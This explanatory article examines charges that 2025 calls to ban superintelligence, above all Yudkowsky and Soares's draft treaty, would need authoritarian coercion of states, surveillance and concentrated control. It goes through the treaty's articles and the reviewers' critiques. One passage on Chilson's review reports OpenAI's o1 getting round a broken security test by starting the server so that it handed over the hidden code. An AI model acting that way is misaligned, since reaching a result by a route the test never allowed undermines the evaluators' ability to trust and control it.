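# Authoritarianism charges against the 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence

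## Calls to halt AI before 2025, and what "authoritarian" means in this dispute

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which urges governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty. A month later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short call for a prohibition that tens of thousands of people signed. Critics argued that enforcing such a ban would require authoritarian power, because governments would have to coerce other states, monitor their own citizens and put one authority in charge of the whole field. Yudkowsky, Soares and several prominent signatories denied this, and the dispute has continued through 2026.

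Superintelligence (ASI), in the wording of the Statement's preamble, means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. These tasks include persuasion and political strategy as well as mathematics and code. The definition sets a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, counted any AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains". His ban would therefore cover a system that beat people at most tasks but lost at a few, while the Statement's might not.

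People who want superintelligence prohibited worry that developers can make AI systems more capable without understanding them well enough to control them. Engineers can learn from failures of ordinary technology, but Yudkowsky argues that a machine much smarter than its makers, pursuing something they did not intend, would leave nobody alive to learn. He noted in 2023 that researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to that year's systems, and he guessed that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. Competition adds to the danger because a company that stopped alone would only fall behind its rivals. Some developers share at least part of the worry. Miotti cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe from AI at between 10 and 25 percent.

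### The appeals of 2023

Whether a call to halt AI is authoritarian depends first on whether it proposes enforcement. In some calls, the signatories name the outcome they want and leave the means open. In an enforcement scheme, the author also specifies who would stop the forbidden work, how they would find it, and what they would do to anyone who continued.

The barest statement of aim was a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions no law, ban, agency or penalty. The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all headed companies whose work a ban would stop. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of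 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said they wanted to help people voice such concerns and to "open up discussion".

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already published a more demanding open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Soares. They wanted the laboratories to carry out a "public and verifiable" pause themselves, and governments to impose a moratorium if that did not happen quickly. They also asked for lasting institutions, including new regulators, outside auditors, and tracking of large pools of computing power. The letter did not specify which body would enforce a moratorium, what the penalty would be, or how to treat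 a country that refused.

Some readers thought even this was drastic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, thinks superintelligence is an existential danger but declined to sign the letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he described the letter as a call for a widespread regime of prior restraint, meaning that developers would need permission before building. He also complained that opponents had for years used it to attack anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if they all wanted a pause.

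Shortly after the letter came out, TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), in which he argued that six months was not enough. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips developers use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

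Press coverage was harsh. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky protested on Twitter that he had never proposed nuclear strikes. A forum comment beginning *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces his posts. He meant that an alliance should be ready to bomb a data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and his text supports him on that point. But the headline had some basis, because he had also written that diplomats should rank preventing AI extinction scenarios above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

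More important for the later dispute, he accepted that it is "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce its readiness to strike an outsider, since most international agreements bind only the states that join them. His precedent was Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a member had posted long extracts from the essay, had argued over the same point. One objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce it. Another answered that a state that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then flouted it could also expect retaliation, possibly military. A third brought up Osirak and Israel's 2007 strike in Syria, neither of which led to war, and got the reply that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a non-nuclear one. That reply seems right, and it undermines the precedent, because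 the country most likely to build a rival cluster in 2023 was China, which has nuclear weapons.

How much force a person will accept to halt AI depends heavily on how likely they think disaster is. Another commenter argued that the plan makes sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom above 99 percent on the present course, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 percent.

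Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, published a full draft treaty in the same year. It would ban any AI system whose development took more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure the size of a training run. It would regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP and ban AGI and superintelligence outright, regardless of computing power. Each state would report its own large concentrations of advanced chips and accept some form of independent inspection. Some of the terms are modest. The draft would protect whistleblowers, support monitoring methods that preserve privacy, and leave disputes between parties to negotiation or other peaceful means. Two other provisions, on suspected individuals and on a new international agency, are closer to what critics feared in 2025.

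### The same objection in 2000

The objection is older than any of these texts. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He admitted that this would take verification "on an unprecedented scale" and that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom of action.

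Joy's critics used this admission against him. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, in an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, argued that a ban that is not completely effective is not effective at all, because it only removes the most responsible developers. Together, Merkle's requirement and Joy's admission lead to the claim that a ban on knowledge needs total surveillance. The philosopher Max More, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), predicted that Joy's policy would end in "authoritarian control while still failing to achieve its purpose". More left the argument for that prediction to another essay and argued in this one that the policy could not work and would deny people cures for disease and ageing.

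The argument of 2000 applies less directly to superintelligence. Joy worried about technologies that need no large facilities or rare materials, so that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them and a ban would have to restrict knowledge itself. Yudkowsky and Miotti were writing about systems trained on great numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count without reading anybody's notes. But both men expected the computing power needed for a dangerous system to fall as methods improve, so both wanted the permitted limit to fall with it. A lower limit would cover more ordinary computing and bring a chip ban closer to the ban on knowledge that Joy's critics had in mind.

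### Three charges under one word

"Authoritarian" ordinarily describes a government that rules without answering to its people and punishes its opponents. Critics charge that a ban on superintelligence would require or produce such power. They have meant at least three things by the charge.

- **Coercion of states.** The members of a treaty force other countries to obey rules that those countries never accepted. The air strike on a non-member's data centre, in Yudkowsky's essay, is the plainest example.
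- **Surveillance of people.** To catch secret projects, governments watch individuals as well as buildings. Under Miotti's draft each state would report to the United Nations Security Council any individual or group that it suspected of trying to develop a highly dangerous system.
- **Concentrated control.** Power gathers in the body that enforces the ban, or in the only body allowed to do the banned research. Miotti's proposed agency would be both. It would check compliance, move the thresholds, carry out its own research on powerful AI, and have the evidence on which the moratorium might end.

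Force by itself does not make any of these calls authoritarian. Yudkowsky argued in his 2023 posts that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that an effective treaty may mean war or sanctions that starve families. He thought it more honest to say so openly, and he distinguished lawful force from the unlawful kind that people usually mean by "violence". In a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he again granted that a ban is "an invocation of force", and added that such force should be predictable and avoidable. This answers the crude charge that any enforced ban is tyranny, but not the better version of the charge. Dictatorships also have laws, some of them quite predictable, so what matters is whether the people under the rules can change them and whether anyone can restrain the enforcer.

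Each form of the charge needs its own answer, because one can be true where another is false. Yudkowsky's 2023 programme involved as much coercion of states as anyone has proposed, but no authority would have kept the technology for itself, since nobody would have been allowed to build it. The allied nuclear powers would still have had a great deal of influence over everyone else. Miotti's draft includes a strong central agency and a duty to report suspects, but does not include air strikes.

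Each form also needs different evidence to settle it. Coercion of states depends on how many governments refuse to join. One forum commenter expected that if the major powers agreed, smaller countries would mostly give way, and that diplomacy and then sanctions would come before any use of force. Surveillance of people depends on engineering, above all on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. Concentrated control depends on who appoints the inspectors, who can dismiss them, and whether the body that polices the research also carries it out. A remedy for one can worsen another. Giving a single agency the sole right to study powerful AI would leave inspectors with fewer legitimate laboratories to watch and less reason to pry into them, but it would also give that agency more power.

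### Why the difference between an aim and a scheme matters

When a proposal sets out an enforcement scheme, critics and defenders can settle much of their disagreement by reading the articles that grant and limit the enforcer's powers. A statement of aim has no such articles, so a critic who calls it authoritarian has to argue that somebody must enforce the ban and that any enforcer strong enough to succeed would be authoritarian.

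In the autumn of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a scheme in the form of a draft treaty on their book's website. The Statement, from the same autumn, states an aim. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Mowshowitz, who signed it, places it between the two collective appeals of 2023. He finds it more prescriptive than the sentence on extinction risk, but he does not read it as a call to pause AI now. He thinks people can usefully establish that they oppose something before they agree on a policy to prevent it.

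Critics can fairly reply that a prohibition, unlike a priority, means little unless someone enforces it, so those who sign one must answer some questions about how it would be enforced. The strength of this reply depends on whether every workable scheme would need authoritarian power or only the one the critic has in mind. If even one scheme could stop superintelligence without such power, the Statement would not imply authoritarianism, though a particular treaty could still be criticized for a bad clause.

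## September 2025: what the book and its draft treaty would enforce

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. It warns about any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". According to The Decoder's article *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and anything else a consolation prize.

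Under the book's proposals, governments would put anyone who holds more than "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" under international monitoring and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. They would also use force against data centres that defy the ban, even at the risk of nuclear war. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a Mindplex review by a writer who rejects the book's forecast, describes this last proposal as threats of military intervention, followed by actual intervention "if softer persuasion fails".

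On the book's website, the authors begin their answer to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* with "Yes. We also advocate a research ban." They grant that something would be lost, but argue that few people would notice the limit, because nine H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip they use as their yardstick, cost at least $270,000 in 2025. They say that if governments set the limit too low, a few people lose interesting projects, and if they set it too high, everyone dies.

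On its own, that argument would justify almost any limit, including one on ordinary laptops. But the treaty the authors drafted for the website doubles the limit to 16 chips, partly because they think a lower one would be too hard to enforce.

### How much weight the draft can bear

The website publishes the scheme as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has fifteen articles with commentary and precedents. The authors write that they are "not policymakers" and not well versed in international law. They call the numbers their best guesses and expect that governments would in practice use several treaties, as they did for nuclear weapons. MIRI's Aaron Scher presented a version on 27 August 2025 in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* and described it as work in progress. MIRI published a fuller text in November, *An International Agreement to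 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

So a critic should not make much of a wrong number or a clumsy clause, since some of the wording is obviously unfinished. Under Article XII, for example, a military action ends once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is gone, and no other article sets up a body of that name. But Yudkowsky and Soares say the draft covers mechanisms they think "would be required" to keep AI developers from endangering humanity, so critics can fairly ask what those mechanisms would do to the people and states under them.

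### The prohibition

Under Article I, states that join the treaty may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and must prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, they also may not permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. They must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in countries that never joined. Only parties to the treaty may own or run AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

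The authors explain this reach over outsiders by comparison with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those exceptions, but the authors think it could not survive one superintelligence, which they rate as comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If they are right, a treaty that bound only its members would be useless, so the coercion of states is central to the design and could not be negotiated away.

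Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The Statement on Superintelligence instead defines it by performance across essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that was brilliant at biology and deception but poor at everything else might fall under the treaty but not the Statement.

No inspector could safely test whether an AI can destroy humanity, so enforcement relies on a presumption in Article II. If a developer breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the parties "assume" that the developer is trying to create superintelligence. This rule would cover a company that trained an oversized translation model, whatever its intent. The article gives the company no way to rebut the presumption, although its government could explain the case to the other parties. The authors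 say their definition of AI may be too broad and should be narrowed to exclude things like spellcheckers.

### The agency and its council

Article III creates the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with a structure borrowed from the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, sets policy and adopts the budget. An Executive Council of 15 approves inspections and oversees the staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold a seat, and the conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, balanced by region. A Director-General runs the technical staff.

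The council's permanent members have no veto, and most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States or China could lose a vote on an inspection of its own territory. This makes the council harder for one great power to capture, but it is also harder to imagine either country ratifying the treaty.

The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can appoint or recall one by a two-thirds vote. The office's emergency power matters a great deal to the charge of concentrated control. When delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the computer cluster size that triggers monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Article III sets no minimum for the new limits and does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue a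 lapsed change.

Council approval is also a fairly low bar. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower the training limit for the whole world. But under Article XIV, an amendment to the main text fails if a single party rejects it. The numerical limits are therefore easy to change, while the agency's basic powers are very hard to expand or reduce.

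Governments could restrain this agency, since they fund it, elect most of its council and can dismiss its head. Individuals could do so only through their governments, and two of the permanent members, China and Russia, do not hold free elections. Individuals also have only indirect control over most other international bodies, but few of those bodies can decide what computations a private citizen may run.

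### Limits on training

Article IV lets anyone train a model without permission if the run uses less than 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run to the agency before it starts. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal. Post-training, which is further training of a finished model, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts all new training of any model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

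The state's duty to report places the burden on the developer. The report includes all the training code, and agency staff get supervised access to all the data. The agency may ask for copies of the model during training and at the end, and can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. If it does not answer within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. A party may appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delay.

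The council can also grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote for fields such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP. The agency must keep declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

These limits would stop companies that were far behind the frontier in 2025. Estimates put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that of gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August, at about 5 × 10^24. The ceiling is a quarter of the first figure and a fifth of the second. The treaty would let monitored data centres keep running existing models, but new ones would have to stay under the ceiling or get an exception.

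An obvious objection is that companies had already trained models far above this ceiling and nobody had died. The authors would reply that, as methods improve, a training run of a size that was harmless in 2025 might not be harmless in 2035. That is a reason to include a margin, but it does not establish how large the margin should be.

### Chips, factories and data centres

Article V concerns anyone who owns a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each party must give the agency a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. The agency must get 14 days' notice before AI chips change hands, even within one country, and the chance to observe the transfer. A broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies its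 destruction.

States would also gather the clusters into facilities that inspectors can monitor. In their notes to *Article V*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that this does not require governments to own anything. A large data centre could stay where it is, privately owned but supervised. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is not too onerous because cloud customers already work that way.

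Under Article VI, the agency would monitor chip production from fabrication through installation, and production would stop wherever the agency could not monitor it. The authors think this is manageable because the industry is so concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that print them.

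The article is harsher on countries outside the treaty. By default, members would refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would also need the agency's authorisation to sell them any other "advanced" chip, which the draft defines as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, a category that includes the processors in modern phones. A country that declined to join could have its imports of ordinary electronics controlled by an agency in which it had no vote. The authors describe the right to make and own AI chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join, though an outsider would more likely call it a threat.

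Article VII applies to data-centre operators and, indirectly, to their customers. The agency would continuously monitor how covered clusters use their chips, through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and sometimes by rerunning a declared job in its own facility to check the declaration. It could slow the chips or restrict the connections between them. If it still could not tell permitted work from forbidden work, the operator would have to switch off the hardware. The definition of a covered cluster gives "every supercomputer" as an example, so weather services and universities would be covered too. A footnote says that the verification methods should be secure and narrowly scoped when possible, to keep military secrets and users' data from the inspectors.

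### A worked example: gaming cards

The authors set the threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident. They say nobody reaches it with a few old gaming consoles. But the treaty measures computing capacity, and video game chips have a lot of it.

The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in half precision, a number format common in AI work. Sixteen of them make 15,840 trillion. Nvidia rates the GeForce RTX 4090, its best gaming card of 2022, at about 330 trillion in the same format, or a third of an H100. So the limit is

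15,840 ÷ 330 = 48 cards.

Forty-eight of the cards cost about $77,000 at the launch price of $1,599 each, less than a sixth of the price of the H100s. They would be much worse for training a large model because each has far less memory, but the draft's count does not include memory.

Nobody has 48 of these gaming cards in a bedroom, but an animation studio, a university laboratory or a big internet café might. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware that was not designed for AI but could be effectively repurposed for it, and chips can count as a cluster because they are in the same place. Read literally, this would cover the café. Its owner would appear on a national register and might have to move the cards to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, which would be less practical for a café than for a studio. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an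 annex. A sensible annex would exempt gaming cards in gaming machines, but it would then have to address people who bought a few hundred gaming machines for the cards. Outside the treaty debate, the think tank IAPS raised a similar concern in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, warning that future consumer cards may be better suited to developing advanced AI.

Owners below the limit would be mostly free of monitoring. States would make a "reasonable effort" to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent (about three of these cards), but the draft does not require anyone to register individual chips, an option that was considered and rejected.

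The 16-chip limit also has to keep unmonitored owners from doing forbidden training, and the calculations on this point are less reassuring. The authors calculate that, on optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The other figures in this table use the same rate.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run free of reporting | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
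| Largest legal post-training run | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Largest legal training run | 10^24 | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | about 8 years |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | about 10 years |

Two years, the period the authors use for comparison, is long enough to discourage most people. But the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could train an existing model past the post-training ceiling in about ten weeks, and would have to report to the agency, through the government, after a week of steady training. Neither rule can work at that scale unless the government learns what people do with unmonitored computers or trusts them to report it. The authors foresee that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the times in the table and bring more owners under inspection.

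Finding the clusters is the harder problem. Satellites and power records can reveal very large data centres. The authors think that intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that below 100 the search "may start to become quite difficult". The legal limit is 16. To find smaller sites, states would require owners to report, go through sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police after suspected smugglers. Tax and customs officials use such powers every day, but the powers are directed at people, so the authors' claim that chips are easy to count holds for large sites and weakens as sites get smaller.

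Owners might eventually keep their chips where they are if the chips could report on their own use. The authors cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that such chips could be ready in two to five years. Until then, the authors see destroying the chips as the only alternative to centralising them.

### Researchers

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* warns that as algorithms improve, the chip limit would have to fall toward the level of ordinary computers. The research ban would prevent this. In effect, the treaty would closely monitor a small number of specialists to avoid having to monitor everyone.

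Article VIII would restrict research on better methods for building frontier models, training methods spread over many sites or suited to consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and faster or more efficient AI chips. A division of the agency would sort this work into "controlled" research, which states would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Researchers could ask the agency to clarify or move the boundary, and the agency could also move it on its own initiative.

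This part of the draft comes closest to Bill Joy's 2000 proposal to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares point to American nuclear secrecy and the secrecy orders the United States has placed on hundreds of cryptography patents as precedents. The legal precedent is weak, as they partly admit. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban on speech is constitutional. A secrecy rule for bomb designs also covers a narrow subject, while "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" describes much of what a university computer science department now teaches.

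Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency that keeps in touch with people in neighbouring fields and penalises forbidden work in proportion to the offence. The international agency could interview researchers, place auditors inside risky organisations, and monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of anyone who used to do restricted research or now works in an adjacent area. A footnote suggests the parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

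The surveillance charge is correct about this article. The draft provides for an international body to track where certain people live and work, even if they have broken no law. It is unclear how many people this would cover. The authors estimate that the researchers with the necessary skills number in the hundreds or low thousands, but add that a conservative count could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Tracking a few thousand people would resemble what governments already do with holders of high security clearances, except that those people volunteered. A system that tracked millions could not be described as targeted.

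The authors hope for less surveillance than the article permits. They expect most scientists to obey a law justified by catastrophic danger, and they mention paying researchers to do other work, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. They also rely a good deal on persuasion, arguing that a leader who understands that a secret project would kill his own family has no motive to run one. That is plausible, but it makes the need for enforcement depend on how many people share the authors' beliefs, and many AI researchers do not.

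### Spying, inspections and disputes

Under Article X, states would use their intelligence services to check on one another. They could use means including satellites, cyber operations and signals interception, so long as they followed generally recognised principles of international law. Members could not hide anything from these methods or interfere with them. The draft encourages but does not require members to spy on non-members too.

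The article also protects informants. An employee who reports a hidden cluster could not legally lose a job, a visa or liberty for it, non-disclosure agreements would be void, and members would offer asylum to the informant's family. This would protect workers against secretive states and companies, though a critic could point out that the system relies on colleagues to report each other.

If the agency has credible information about a site, a majority of the council can order a "challenge inspection". The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the treaty. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, although the council can change that number by majority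 vote.

Article XI deals with disputes between states. A party under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Only governments can bring a case. A researcher whose work is prohibited, or the owner of a confiscated cluster, would have only the remedies their own country's courts provide, which would be weak in some member countries.

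### Force

Article XII allows parties to take "protective actions" against members and non-members alike, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A party needs credible evidence that somebody is pursuing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty. Under the presumption in Article II, evidence of a single unauthorised training run above the limit would count as evidence of that aim.

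The article also limits the use of force. Except in emergencies, a state must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any force must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The state may not use the action as a pretext to annex territory, change a regime or take resources. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and under what conditions it will stop, and must stop once those conditions are met.

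But Article XII authorises "a State Party" to act without anyone's permission, and the council reviews the action afterwards. It is odd that inspecting a suspicious building takes a majority vote of the council when a single government can decide to bomb it. The authors could defend this on grounds of speed, since even a day of debate might be too long. Even so, the clause would combine coercion of states with concentrated control, because in practice the power would belong to the few countries able to strike a data centre on another continent, and these are largely the permanent members of the council that would judge them afterwards.

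The legal basis is also weak. The article appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and extends it to pre-emptive action. The Charter grants that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Treaty members would agree not to regard measured protective actions as provocative and not to retaliate, but non-members would have made no such agreement. In 2023, forum readers objected to Yudkowsky's essay on the grounds that bombing a country outside a treaty does not enforce the treaty. The same objection applies to this text, and a nuclear-armed non-member could respond with force.

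Under Article XV, a state may withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it must hand over or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment under the agency's supervision. After it leaves, other states may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. If voters elected a government that promised to quit, it could give up the country's seat and vote, but the ban would still apply.

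## September 2025 to early 2026: reviewers who called the book's programme authoritarian

Reviewers who discussed enforcement mostly relied on the book's few pages on policy and ignored the draft treaty on its website, so they rarely mentioned the clauses most open to the authoritarianism charge, such as the one that would let an agency track where researchers live and work.

### Chilson's charge

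Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his review for the February/March 2026 issue of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he listed the measures that Yudkowsky and Soares want and called them "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

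He argues that a government that bans AI research interferes with far more of life than one that bans a single weapon, because AI is a general-purpose technology that people can apply to almost anything. He says it already brings large benefits in health and productivity. He adds that "militarized international bodies" would enforce the ban, and concludes that the programme would put the whole world on a "permanent wartime footing".

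Chilson does not explain how a war footing would become authoritarian rule at home, but governments at war censor newspapers, watch suspected enemies and take over industries. Citizens tolerate these measures partly because they expect the war to end, whereas the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want might last for decades.

Later in the review he says that few people publicly endorse Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals, but that talk of certain extinction makes people more willing to concentrate control of AI in governments and "incumbent firms". That claim is about the effect of the rhetoric. Under the programme itself, the leading AI companies would lose a great deal, because they could no longer train more powerful models. Cloud companies might gain, since the draft treaty would push owners of small clusters to move their chips into large supervised data centres.

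### Checking his quotations

Chilson copies the authors' words accurately but stretches the meaning of two quotations. After listing the chip limit, the research ban and the airstrikes, he writes that the authors claim "these measures" won't make much difference to most people's daily lives. In the book, that sentence ends "if some mad scientists are put out of a job", so it is about a few researchers losing their work. Just before it, the authors do write that the world need not change "all that much for most people". Chilson has their general attitude right, but the sentence he cites is not about daily life after airstrikes.

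The other quotation, that the measures "wouldn't make much of a difference with regard to state power", comes from the book's website. In their answer to *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say this about banning research on the path to smarter-than-human AI, not about inspections, chip registers or strikes. But the question was about government power in general, and they go on to say that banning one more technology would not "plunge the world into totalitarianism". Chilson's version exaggerates their view, but it isn't false.

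His paraphrases are looser. He says the authors want all AI research to stop at once. The book asks leaders to prepare treaties against research "that could result in superintelligence", and the draft treaty would allow existing models and supervised exceptions in fields such as medicine. Still, the book would outlaw publishing research into "more efficient and powerful AI techniques". His reference to "militarized international bodies" is a mistake, because national armed forces would carry out the strikes.

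He also leaves out the steps that come before force. In the book's example, the United States, Britain, China and Russia all take the danger seriously, and another nuclear power starts building a data centre to advance AI. The four must explain that the project frightens them and ask the country to stop. They should offer it membership of the treaty on equal terms, and warn that they will otherwise destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike. These steps make the force easier to predict and avoid, though it is still coercion.

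### Whether the danger justifies the measures

Most of the review is about the forecast behind the programme. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects that this assumes the conclusion, because anything intelligent enough then acts on the world by definition, whereas an economist can understand markets without directing them. He says large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, only predict the next element in a sequence, and that when companies build "agents" from them, engineers write the parts that set goals and make plans.

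This bears on the charge, because if Chilson is right about the technology, governments would be using force on other countries for nothing.

His claim about agents is weak, though, because developers also train the models themselves to complete tasks. The book describes a security test of o1, an OpenAI model, in which the server that o1 was supposed to break into had accidentally not been started. The model found a way to start the server so that it would return the hidden code directly, a plan no engineer had written. The episode shows that trained models can steer toward a goal as well as predict, though it doesn't show that a more capable system would want to harm anyone.

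Chilson's better argument is that complex systems such as markets, societies and ecosystems react to whatever anyone does to them, and that some cannot be predicted efficiently with any amount of computing power. A superintelligence would therefore face the same uncertainty that defeats human planners. Somebody who believes this will also doubt that an international agency can tell which computations are dangerous. Chilson says the book's methods of control would make it harder for humanity to solve difficult problems.

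### Reviewers who called the plan harsh or unworkable

Other critics disliked the plan without calling it authoritarian. Two used the word "draconian", which is a different complaint, because an elected parliament can pass a draconian law and later repeal it.

The critic in Transformer's *Book Review* finds the measures understandable given Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that the next training run might be fatal, but complains that they explain too little about why governments should adopt these measures and why others would fail. The critic also thinks they describe their policies in the most shocking way possible, when they could have pointed out that threats of military force implicitly stand behind all international agreements. That claim is too broad, since countries don't threaten force over breaches of a postal convention, though it is closer to the truth for weapons treaties.

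In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 April 2026, Yudkowsky explains why he prefers to be blunt. He argues that wars often start because one government fails to predict when another will use force. He cites a historical view that Hitler mistook Britain's polite warnings over Poland for softness, and says that Saddam Hussein misread diplomatic signals in a similar way before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, Yudkowsky would want the United States and China to tell it plainly that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know how that would end, but he is willing to take the risk.

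Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligent AI, reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. She reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think limits like the book's eight-chip threshold cannot be implemented, and would wreck the global economy if they were. Frontier training runs already used tens of thousands of chips.

In her view, such strict controls make sense only to somebody who believes, among other things, that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that this AI will improve its own code so well that the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. Many researchers instead expect several competing AIs to become more capable over several years, giving people many chances to catch them misbehaving. If these researchers are right, milder rules might be enough, and the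 force in the book's plan would be much harder to justify.

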